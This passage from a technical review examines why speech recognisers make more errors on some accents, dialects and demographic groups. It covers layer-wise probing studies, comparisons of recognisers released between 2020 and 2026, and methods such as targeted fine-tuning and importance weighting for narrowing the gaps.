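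The gap at each layer is the average absolute difference between each group's word error rate (WER) and the overall WER. The same groups, mainly non-native speakers and children, did worse in every encoder. Their WER was already slightly higher in the first layers, where the probes could hardly recognise anything. The gap grew as overall WER fell from layer to layer, and it was close to its largest in the layers with the lowest WER. In Whisper-medium it kept growing up to the layer with the lowest WER, while in most of the other encoders it levelled off or shrank a little just before that layer.

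Part of this growth may come from the WER scale, because the groups can't differ by much when a probe gets nearly every word wrong for everyone. A gap that opens as WER falls from 95% to 30% therefore doesn't show that the later layers add bias. They may only reveal a difference that was already there. The gap at the best layers matters more in practice because developers would use those layers.

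The researchers also trained probes to identify the speaker, and the pattern reversed. The layers that identified speakers best did so about equally well for all groups. So the encoders have difficulty turning non-native speech into words, not capturing non-native voices in general.

### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers the encoder produces. Herron and colleagues chose it because such a simple model has little capacity to develop its own bias, so any accuracy gap should come from the encoder. They acknowledge that a more powerful decoder might correct some of the bias, but doubt it would remove all of it, because the most powerful recognisers also have gaps.

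The choice of probing head affects results. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) compared nine encoders using two heads for each task. Except in recognition of audiobook speech, the ranking of the encoders changed considerably with the head. In speaker verification, replacing the usual head cut errors by up to 46.5%. An encoder that performs poorly with one head may hold the information in a form that the head can't extract.

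There is evidence of this for African American English, in which speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tess". Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, took words ending in "nt" or "nd" from recordings of speakers in Washington and Detroit. They trained a small neural network to tell the two endings apart, using only the encoder's output for the "n" in words where the final consonant was missing. At the best layers, the network was 93% to 96% accurate on fully pronounced words from other speakers. The encoder had processed the whole utterance, and Mojarad and Tang don't mention keeping the test words separate from the training words, so the network may have learned to recognise particular words instead of traces of the lost consonant. Either way, the encoder's output contained enough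 information to recover the ending, so a recogniser that gets such a word wrong may be failing to use that information.

### Fine-tuning and attempts to hide the speaker

Herron and colleagues next fine-tuned the encoders on a subset of English Common Voice and repeated the measurements. WER fell, particularly in the later layers, but the gaps between groups stayed about the same size, so they grew relative to WER.

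They also tried to make recognition fairer by controlling what the encoder retains about the speaker. This method adds two classifiers trained to identify the speaker, one on a middle layer and one near the top. Training adjusts the encoder to make the middle classifier more accurate and, by reversing the direction of the adjustment, to make the top one less accurate. The aim is for the encoder to use information about the voice early on and discard it before producing words. This method hardly changed the gaps either.

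One reason may be that hiding who is speaking doesn't hide the accent. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, trained probes to detect a speaker's group from each layer. After ordinary fine-tuning for recognition, gender and age became much harder to detect in the later layers, and the speaker-hiding method removed still more of this information. Dialect and native status remained about as easy to detect as before, probably because recognition depends on them. For example, many speakers in the American South pronounce "pen" like "pin", so a recogniser needs information about the speaker's dialect to choose the right word.

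Herron and colleagues' results show that ordinary fine-tuning can't be expected to close the gap as a side effect. They leave open whether fine-tuning can help a particular accent, because the training data was general English from Common Voice, not speech chosen for the groups that were doing badly. Targeted data can work much better, as the experiments with a few Indian and Korean recordings suggest. *Accented Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that mixing about 45 hours of accented speech into the fine-tuning of wav2vec 2.0 models cut WER on accented speech from 28.8% to 20.4%, with no change on a control set of short queries.

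### Shifted sounds and scattered sounds

Whether a small sample can correct an encoder's bias depends on the kind of bias. Suppose an encoder places one vowel at 0 and another at 2 on some scale, and the head separates them at 1.

| Accent | Vowel centres | Standard deviation | Error with boundary at 1 | Error with the best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| B | 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
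| C | 0 and 2 | 0.8 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Accent B's vowels are shifted, so a few clips in that accent are enough to move the boundary to 1.5 and remove the extra errors, although a head also used for accent A would then do worse on A. Accent C's vowels are centered in the right place but more scattered, so no other boundary would do better, and training the head on more clips won't help.

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error in six encoders in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, using speech from 951 Sonos speakers. They trained linear probes to identify individual speech sounds, either on one group alone or on a balanced mixture with the same total number of speakers. With balanced training, the best and worst of the three dialect groups (native, Latino and Asian speakers) differed by 4.5% to 7.7%, depending on the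 encoder. Training on a group's own speech helped that group slightly at many layers, but the benefit was not significant for every encoder, and the same groups still scored lowest in the layers that performed well. Children did no better with a probe trained only on children.

The researchers also measured scatter directly, as the distance between a speaker's examples of a sound and that speaker's most similar other examples of it. Groups with lower accuracy had more scatter. They conclude that scatter is probably a greater obstacle to fairness than shift. This would also help explain why the speaker-hiding method fails, since it is better suited to removing shifts.

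The program that marked where each sound began and ended may have been less accurate for some groups, which would make their sounds look more scattered than they are. The experiment also kept the encoder frozen while training the probes. Training the encoder on accented speech might reduce the scatter, and the gains from targeted fine-tuning suggest that something like this happens.

### An encoder trained only on French

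Herron and colleagues found that an encoder pretrained only on French showed the same pattern towards non-native speakers of English as the English encoders did. This suggests that a shortage of accented English in pretraining is not the whole cause of the gap. If it were, the French encoder should treat all English accents about equally, because it has had almost no exposure to any of them. They conclude that some groups in the test data are probably inherently harder to model.

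The result is evidence against the simplest version of the data-scarcity explanation, but it is consistent with several others. Second-language speakers vary more in pronunciation and rhythm than native speakers, so an encoder may need more examples to cover them. The French recordings may also have contained few non-native speakers, in which case the encoder was trained on little second-language speech in any language. How hard second-language speech is also depends on the encoder's design and training method, so another kind of encoder might not have the same difficulty.

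For American regional dialects in Sonos, the French encoder was the only self-supervised encoder without a significant link between lower WER and larger gaps. In Fair-Speech, it and two English encoders also lacked this link for native status and age. The evidence is therefore strongest for the broad contrast between native and non-native speakers in one collection, and weaker for contrasts such as that between Scottish and American English.

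*Don't speak too fast* (2021) varied the pretraining data of speech encoders and found that an even balance of men and women wasn't necessary for good results, while slower speech led to better performance overall. This offers some indirect support for the view that the make-up of the pretraining data isn't the only thing that matters. The paper didn't vary accent. Pretraining the same encoder several times with different shares of, say, Indian English and comparing the accuracy gaps between accents would settle the question.

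### When extra data from a group matters

The scaling formula describes how a group's error falls with its own data but doesn't explain why the effect is large for some groups and absent for others. Alloula and colleagues propose that the size of the effect depends on the pretrained model. According to their latent separation hypothesis, extra data from a group matters when the model's internal representation separates that group from the others.

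Their simplest example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. A model trained to tell odd digits from even ones represents red and green digits almost alike, so it does equally well on red digits whether or not its later training includes any. It represents digits below five differently from higher ones, and its accuracy on either group drops sharply when later training leaves that group out.

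To measure separation, the researchers take examples with the same correct label and calculate the total variation distance between the two groups. This is the largest difference between the groups' chances of falling in any one region of the representation. It is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap. They prove that if the distance is at most ε, then for two heads trained on the same frozen encoder with different mixtures of the groups,

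difference in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

A head divides the representation into regions, one for each label. If the groups fall in every region about equally often, any head's accuracy on one group must be within ε of its overall accuracy. A group's accuracy can therefore differ between two heads by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies. With ε = 0.03 and overall accuracies that differ by one point, changing the mixture can alter a group's accuracy by at most seven points. With ε = 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so it doesn't restrict how much the group's accuracy can change.

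The theorem implies that groups close together can't gain much from a change of mixture, but it doesn't guarantee that groups far apart will gain.

Alloula and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%, kept the total fixed and fitted a straight line to the accuracy on that group. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by 14 points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. Varying the share of an age group made no difference in the X-ray data, while varying the share of photographs from a particular collection made one of the largest differences in the skin data. More separated groups generally had steeper slopes. A group's share of the pretraining data did not reliably predict its slope.

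These effects are modest. At a slope of 0.14, raising a group's share from 5% to 12% would add about one point of accuracy. In the worked example for the scaling formula, the same change cut the error by ten points. A straight line understates the effect of the first few examples, but the researchers found that slopes at the extremes were only about twice as steep. When they trained only the last layer, which is closest to training a detection head on a frozen encoder, no accuracy slope exceeded 0.02.

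They also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity. Adding a penalty on separation during pretraining reduced the distance between groups in the X-ray data from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope fell from 0.01 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The theorem can't explain the change in slope, because it allows a difference of any size even at a distance of 0.87.

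### What the hypothesis would predict for accents

None of these tests used speech, so any prediction about accents is an inference. For a language detector, the relevant distance would be between clips with the same label, such as Malaysian and American clips labelled "English". If the encoder represents these similarly, replacing American training clips with Malaysian ones should hardly change the accuracy on Malaysian speech, but if it represents them differently, the replacement could change it substantially. For a recogniser, the relevant distance would be between the same speech sounds in the two accents.

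Speech recognisers encode differences between some accents. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a linear probe could distinguish New Zealand, Welsh, South African and Indian English in the encoder of Whisper-large-v3. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) found that accent could still be decoded from deep layers of two other recognisers, although it attributes part of the separation to differences in recording conditions. However, a probe's success doesn't establish that these differences affect the transcribed words, because the probe may be using a feature that is irrelevant to transcription.

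One older result fits the hypothesis well. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English with Transfer Learning* (2022) fine-tuned recognisers on about five hours of speech from people with a single first language. For all six accents tested, these recognisers did better on their own accent than one trained on several accents. Training on Vietnamese speakers also helped Mandarin speakers, but training on Hindi speakers helped only Hindi speakers and made recognition worse for everyone else. This is what one would expect if the encoder's representations of Hindi-accented English were far from those of the other accents, but the paper's comparison didn't measure that distance.

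In the probes trained on individual Sonos groups, however, a group's own data barely helped. Both findings can be true if most of the benefit comes from changing the encoder, as it did in the image and text experiments.

A developer with few clips would also have trouble measuring the separation. Small samples inflate estimates of total variation distance, and even a random split of the skin photographs had a distance above 0.25. An accent with 40 clips could look distinct by chance. Splitting another accent's clips at random into groups of the same size would give a baseline.

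### Perturbing accent directions inside a recogniser

*ACES* (Parekh, 2026) instead studies the link between accent and errors by interfering with the accent information in a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on audiobooks. The study used 100 Common Voice clips from each of seven English accents. Parekh searched layers 2 to 6 of the model's twelve and found accent easiest to detect in layer 3, where eight directions were enough to identify it with 96.3% accuracy.

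Parekh then used a program to design noise that would increase recognition errors, and added it to the recordings. The noise was far too quiet to hear. In one version, the program also pushed the output of layer 3 along the eight accent directions. In a second, it used eight random directions, and in a third, it had no preferred direction.

| Recording | Average WER | US English | Indian English | Highest − lowest | Highest ÷ lowest |
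|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7% | 19.4% | 40.7% | 21.3 points | 2.10 |
| Noise, no preferred direction | 46.3% | 28.4% | 56.7% | 29.7 points | 2.05 |
| Noise, random directions | 41.7% | 23.2% | 54.1% | 30.9 points | 2.33 |
| Noise, accent directions | 43.1% | 24.5% | 56.3% | 31.8 points | 2.30 |

The accent gap grew by half, from 21.3 to 31.8 points, but almost all of that growth also occurred with random directions. Accent directions added only 0.9 points, and the gap measured as a ratio was slightly smaller than with random directions. Parekh argues that the extra effect is real because WER was higher for six of the seven accents and the difference disappeared when the directions came from shuffled accent labels. With stronger noise, the difference between accent and random directions grew to 4.8 points. This suggests a real effect, but the study reports no confidence intervals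 and used a single random seed. The safer conclusion is that many kinds of disturbance easily degrade recognition of accents with high error rates.

Parekh also removed half of the accent component from layer 3. Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0% and the gap from 21.3 to 21.7 points, although the removal should have helped if accent were merely a distraction. Parekh's explanation is that the same directions distinguish both accents and speech sounds, so weakening them makes words harder to recognise. The removal brought no visible benefit, but changes this small don't establish harm. Parekh also attributes a 0.5-point fall in the gap on the noisy recordings to random variation. Kim and colleagues greatly improved the accuracy of language detection by removing a single direction, but that task doesn't need the vowel details that a recogniser uses to tell words apart.

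Moving accented speech towards a standard accent may work better than erasing the accent. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference between standard and accented speech in each layer of Qwen2-Audio, a model that combines a speech encoder with a language model. Adding this difference to a middle layer lowered WER for all eight accents tested, from 14.3% to 10.2% for Hindi speakers and from 26.7% to 6.8% for Scottish speakers. The true gains are probably smaller, because the researchers tried 32 layers and four strengths on the same clips used to report the results, and they had chosen half of those clips because the unmodified model got them wrong.

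## Accent gaps in large recognisers, 2020 to 2026

Recognisers trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech still make more errors on some accents than on others. Larger models often have a smaller gap between accents in percentage points of word error rate (WER), but a higher ratio between the accents' error rates. No study of recognisers this large has varied only the amount of training data, so the evidence comes from comparing finished systems that also differ in size, design and purpose.

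### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. Average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. WER was above 50% for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

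The researchers then looked for the cause. Missing vocabulary could not explain much, because 98% to 99% of the words that each group used appeared in the recognisers' output. Black speakers' wording was also slightly easier to predict on average, with a perplexity of 45 under the language model GPT-2, compared with 55 for white speakers. The researchers also found 206 pairs of identical phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five recognisers, WER on these phrases was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The ratio was about the same as in the full interviews, although the difference fell from 16 points to 10.

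Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from pronunciation, including rhythm and intonation, probably because the training recordings included too few Black speakers. The identical phrases used by both groups are good evidence that pronunciation alone can produce a gap, but they can't rule out grammar as another cause, because they exclude constructions that only one group uses. For example, African American English often omits "is" or "are". "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305 under GPT-2, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

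Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the effect of this omission in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers, using five recognisers. A missing "is" or "are" raised an utterance's WER more than a dropped final consonant ("tes" for "test"), which mainly affected the word it occurred in. When an utterance had both features, their effects added up, and neither clearly amplified the other. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser had lower WER overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. Grammar therefore seems to matter more than the 2020 study suggested, although grammatical features are less frequent. A linguist working with Koenecke and colleagues counted an average of 0.5 per clip, compared with 3.5 pronunciation features.

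The 2020 comparison also mixed race with region. The white speakers lived in California, and the Black speakers in North Carolina, New York State and Washington, DC. Region probably does not explain the whole gap, because WER also varied with how much African American English people used. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of its features, the median WER was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many features per word, the median was 38%. However, the Princeville interviews were older and recorded on cassette tape, which may have added some errors.

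### Four commercial recognisers in the Pacific Northwest

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the regional problem by using only long-term residents of Washington State. The speakers, four Black, four white, four ChicanX (Mexican American) and four Yakama (a Native American people of the region), read single words in the frame "write ___ today". The researchers ran the recordings through four commercial recognisers in 2022.

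| Recogniser | Black | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

IBM's recogniser had the same WER for Black and white speakers, although according to the paper's text, white speakers had the lowest error rate under every system. Its WER was much higher for ChicanX speakers, at 35%.

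Four people per group are too few to rank the groups. If speakers' scores within a group had a standard deviation of 15 points, a test of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. Scores probably vary less when people read a word list, but one unusual voice could still shift a group's average by several points.

Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to vowels, such as whether a speaker pronounces "pin" and "pen" alike, but their error counts offer little support for this. Only 13 of the 1,854 errors Apple's recogniser made on the Black speakers coincided with any of the three pronunciation features they counted. The identical wording suggests that pronunciation matters, but these three features can't account for most of the errors.

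### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Metzger and colleagues tested whether accent gaps shrink as new recognisers come out. They compared 16 systems, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech in October 2021 to Meta's Omnilingual in November 2025, on eight datasets from four collections. None of the development teams had used these collections to evaluate their systems. For each dataset, the researchers measured the WER gap between a standard accent, usually mainstream American English, and the accent with the highest average WER.

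Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and American readings from *The Little Prince*. The researchers tested for a trend by calculating the rank correlation between a system's release date and the size of its gap, where −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. Only two of the eight datasets showed a statistically significant decline, with correlations of −0.75 for Irish English and −0.60 for one set of Vietnamese-accented speech. The system that did best on the Vietnamese accent still had a gap of 10 points. The Irish gap grew again in the latest systems and was back at its average of about 9 points by the end of 2025.

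The other six datasets show no significant trend, but the test could easily miss a slow or irregular improvement. With only 16 systems, a rank correlation has to be about 0.5 or stronger to reach significance. The result does rule out a decline steady enough to make the problem disappear on its own within a few years.

Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, cases where a later system had a higher WER than an earlier one. The next table gives the average setback in WER points.

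| Dataset | Accent with the highest WER | Setback, that accent | Setback, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
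| ALLSTAR, sentence list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, sentence list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

In every dataset, setbacks were larger for the accent with the highest WER, and the difference was significant in all but the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. The largest setback was for speakers of Nkore, a language of Uganda, whose WER was 65 points higher with MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper. Some of this pattern comes from measuring setbacks in percentage points. If every WER rose by a third, a WER of 30% would rise by 10 points and a WER of 6% by only 2.

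The researchers' explanation is that developers notice setbacks only on the speech they test. Of 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports, all included mainstream American English and 12 took accent diversity into account.

The 16 systems don't form a single line of development, because eight organisations built them for different purposes. Meta designed MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and its developers reported that Whisper did better on some standard tests. Carnegie Mellon University built OWSM to try to reproduce Whisper with public data. A newer system doesn't necessarily have more training data, either. Metzger and colleagues accept that the teams worked in different conditions, but argue that the comparison is still reasonable because the whole field competes on WER.

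Given this objection, the results can't show that a particular developer who doubled the training data would fail to narrow the gap. They are still useful to a company replacing its recogniser with a newer one, because it chooses from the same mix of products. The company can't assume that speakers of every accent will benefit.

### Larger models from the same family

Comparing models from one family removes much of this objection. In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham (2025) tested ten models, including several sizes of Whisper. Their fairest comparison uses the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same paragraph. The differences and ratios below are calculated from their error rates.

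| Whisper model | First-language speakers | Second-language speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

On the 69-word paragraph, the smallest model would make about eight errors for a second-language speaker and the largest about three. For a first-language speaker, the smallest would make about two and a half errors and the largest fewer than one. Larger models therefore remove more errors for second-language speakers, but a bigger share of the errors for first-language speakers. Veliche and colleagues found the same split between absolute and relative reductions when they compared income groups.

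Roll and Graham emphasise the relative gap and conclude that the disparity gets worse as models improve. In their headline figures, the gap rises from 244% for Whisper-tiny to 504% for Whisper-medium. However, these figures compare careful readings by first-language speakers with language-learner assessments from a different collection. The relative gap rises less when everyone reads the same text.

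Their results also cover Canary-1B, an NVIDIA recogniser trained on 85,000 hours of speech, about an eighth of Whisper's original 680,000. On the same paragraph, its WER was 0.8% for first-language speakers and 4.0% for second-language speakers, almost identical to Whisper-large's. This comparison gives no sign that eight times as much data narrows the gap. It doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, though, because the two models also differ in design and in how their developers selected the recordings.

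### Invented words on Indian-accented speech

A larger model can also do worse on an accent than a smaller one. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* compares nine models on Common Voice clips in six accents. One is wav2vec 2.0 without a language model, three are Whisper models of different sizes, and five replace the usual decoder with a large language model pretrained on text. The table leaves out the accents of England, which never had the highest or lowest WER.

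| Model | Australian | Canadian | US | African | Indian | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 13.2% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 25.2% | 2.13 |
| Whisper-small | 8.0% | 6.3% | 11.5% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 3.23 |
| Whisper-medium | 6.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 3.15 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 5.2% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 9.6% | 11.1% | 2.72 |
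| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.4% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 1.82 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 2.00 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 5.0% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 3.30 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 4.7% | 4.3% | 10.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 3.74 |

Whisper-large-v3 has about six times as many parameters as Whisper-small, but its WER on Indian accents was higher, at 19.0% compared with 17.6%. It made fewer substitutions (8.3% of the words spoken, compared with 12.9%) but more insertions (9.6%, compared with 3.2%). With Whisper-medium's insertion rate of 1.5%, the large model's WER would have been about 11%. On American and Canadian accents, its insertion rate was below 1%.

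About 43% of the inserted words came from loops, in which the decoder keeps repeating a phrase such as "the 1st day of". Another 48% were mostly harmless function words, and 9% changed the meaning. In one transcript, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The incorrect version is fluent, so a reader who couldn't hear the recording would have no reason to doubt it.

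The insertions are a real weakness in this test, but the ranking of the large and small models could change with another set of clips. The 511 Indian clips contain roughly 5,100 words, so a difference of 1.4 points is only about 70 words, and two or three long loops could account for all of it.

Whisper-large-v3 did not have this problem in a different test. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 accents, with 10 to 16 speakers per accent. They had not previously published the recordings, so it is unlikely that any model had trained on them. Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 11.9% on Indian accents, lower than on 11 of the other 13. The previous version, large-v2, had a WER of 33.0% on the same speech, more than double its rate on most other accents. Whether a model has a severe problem with one accent can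 therefore depend on the model version and the collection of recordings used to test it.

Whisper's accuracy also depended heavily on how the calls were divided. Large-v3 had an average WER of 10.7% when people marked the boundaries between utterances and 42.9% when a program cut the audio every 30 seconds. A test on short, tidy clips would miss these errors.

Some recognisers have little difficulty with Indian accents. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* compared English speakers from six first-language groups and reports that both of its models had the lowest error rates for Hindi speakers and the highest for Vietnamese speakers. One model's WER was 2.4% for Hindi speakers and 18.1% for Vietnamese speakers. Roll and Graham also found higher error rates for people whose first language uses tone to distinguish words, as Vietnamese and Mandarin do. "Indian English" is a broad label, so the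 clips in one collection may not resemble those in another.

Silence and noise can also widen the gaps. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports that when silence lasting a quarter of each clip's length was inserted, Whisper-small's WER on African accents more than quadrupled while its WER on Canadian accents barely moved, so the ratio between accents rose from 3.2 to 15. With moderate background noise, the ratio for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most even model on clean recordings, rose from 1.82 to 2.96.

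### Error rates for Black speakers

The same paper compares the nine models on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands, where Black speakers had the highest WER under every model.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Black ÷ white | Highest ÷ lowest, seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 | 4.04 |
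| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 1.3 | 3.28 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.7 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.4 | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 1.3 | 2.53 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 | 2.28 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest word error rate (WER) for Black speakers, 8.5%, but its WER for white speakers was only 2.8%, so the ratio between the two was high, at 3.03. The model with the lowest ratio, wav2vec 2.0, had a WER above 40% for Black speakers.

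The paper concludes that decoders built from large language models don't widen racial gaps, because the ratio of the highest to the lowest WER among the seven groups is mostly lower for them than for the Whisper models. But Black speakers' WER was 1.1 times white speakers' under Whisper-large-v3 and 3.0 times under Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Whisper's ratio across all seven groups is high mainly because its WER for Asian speakers was only 3.3%.

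Error rates were higher for men than for women with all nine models, as they were in Veliche and colleagues' tests, so gender may again explain part of these differences.

### The audio compression explanation

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* proposes that accuracy differs between accents mainly because of how much a model compresses the sound before it reaches the language model. Qwen3-ASR compresses the encoder's output only a little, while Granite-Speech uses a small network, called a Q-former, to condense each stretch of sound into fewer vectors. Canary-Qwen is in between. If accents differ in fine details of timing and vowel quality, heavy compression might discard details the language model needs to recognise words in a less familiar accent.

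Three models of roughly similar size fit this idea. The ratio between accents was 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 2.00 for Canary-Qwen and 3.30 for Granite-Speech-2B. When the researchers blanked out 30% of the audio, repeated words made up 3% of the inserted words for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 30% for Canary-Qwen and about half for the two Granite models.

But three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. They also differ in their encoders, language models and training recordings, and the paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of training data. The pattern is weaker across all nine models. Qwen3-ASR-0.6B uses the same light compression as the larger Qwen model, yet its ratio was 2.72, well above Canary-Qwen's. On Fair-Speech, Granite-Speech-2B had a lower ratio between ethnic groups than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The paper suggests that compression harms the cues that matter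 for accent more than those that matter for ethnicity, but gives no separate evidence for this.

The call-centre recordings give partial support. In Beck and colleagues' results, the highest WER is about 3.0 times the lowest for both Granite models, and between 2.3 and 2.4 times for Canary-Qwen and both Qwen models. Granite is again less even than the others, but light and medium compression look the same. The larger Qwen model was no more even than the smaller one here. A proper test would train one model several times on the same recordings, changing only the compression.

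### Systems tested in late 2026

Results from the second half of 2026 show that gaps remain in newer products. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested gpt-realtime-2, an OpenAI model that listens and replies in speech, by asking it the same questions in different synthetic voices. Its answers were 5.7 percentage points less accurate for Mandarin-accented voices than for General American ones, and a second commercial model had a gap of 4.8 points. Both models gave wrong answers 1.9 times as often for the Mandarin-accented voices, close to the ratio that Koenecke and colleagues found for transcription errors six years earlier. But the two ratios measure different things, because a model can mishear a word and still answer correctly.

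*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a word error rate of about 38% for both Whisper Large and another large recogniser on Nepali-accented English, compared with 2% to 3% on LibriSpeech audiobooks. According to the paper, this isn't a controlled comparison. The recordings and texts differ as well as the accents, so the effect of accent could be much smaller than 35 percentage points.

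Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), researchers at the British bank NatWest, found much smaller gaps within Britain in *Mind the Accent Gap*. They recorded 90 people asking questions about their finances and sorted them by accent into Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British groups. They tested recognisers on the recordings, both unaltered and with added noise, echo and other distortions. With most of the recognisers, average WER differed by only 1.5 to 3.3 points between the four groups, and Scottish speakers often did better than southern English ones.

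The exception was Qwen3-ASR-1.7B in a live setting. When it processed whole recordings, its WER was 11.4% for Scottish speakers and between 10.2% and 11.8% for the other groups. When it processed the audio in one-second pieces, as a voice assistant might to respond quickly, WER rose to 22.2% for Scottish speakers but only to about 13% for the other groups. The paper doesn't explain why WER rose so much more for Scottish speakers. The model and its training data were the same in both tests, so a developer who tested only whole recordings would have missed the gap.

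## Ways to narrow the gap with little accented data

A developer who can't recruit more speakers can give the existing accented clips more weight, find or synthesise extra clips, train only a small part of the model, or give the model a few examples with each recording it transcribes. In most experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on suitable speech brings the largest gain. Methods designed for fairness add less, and some narrow the gap partly by making recognition worse for the majority.

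### Weighting the clips

Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model's output is far from the correct text or label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all clips, so an accent with 1% of the clips has about 1% of the influence. Importance weighting multiplies each clip's loss by its group's share of users (γ) divided by the group's share of the training set (α):

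minimise Σ_g (γ_g ÷ α_g) × (total loss on the clips of group g)

Suppose 20% of users have accent B, but only 10 of 1,000 training clips are in that accent. Each B clip gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20, and each of the other clips gets 0.80 ÷ 0.99 = 0.81. On average, the weighted training loss then equals the loss across users.

Such large weights make training unstable. If the model trains on batches of 16 clips drawn at random, about six batches in seven contain no B clip. When a batch contains just one, that clip has 62% of the batch's total weight, so a cough or a wrong transcript in it can dominate the update.

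The weights also make the estimate less precise. If losses vary equally in both groups, the 1,000 weighted clips estimate the users' average loss only as precisely as about 215 unweighted ones. With 200 B clips and 800 others, every weight would be 1 and the estimate would have the full precision of 1,000 clips. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights are already ideal, a different allocation with different weights gives the same expected loss with less variance.

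Drawing the B clips more often, instead of weighting them, avoids the jumps between batches. But each of the ten clips then appears about 20 times in every 1,000 draws, and the model may memorize those ten recordings instead of learning the accent.

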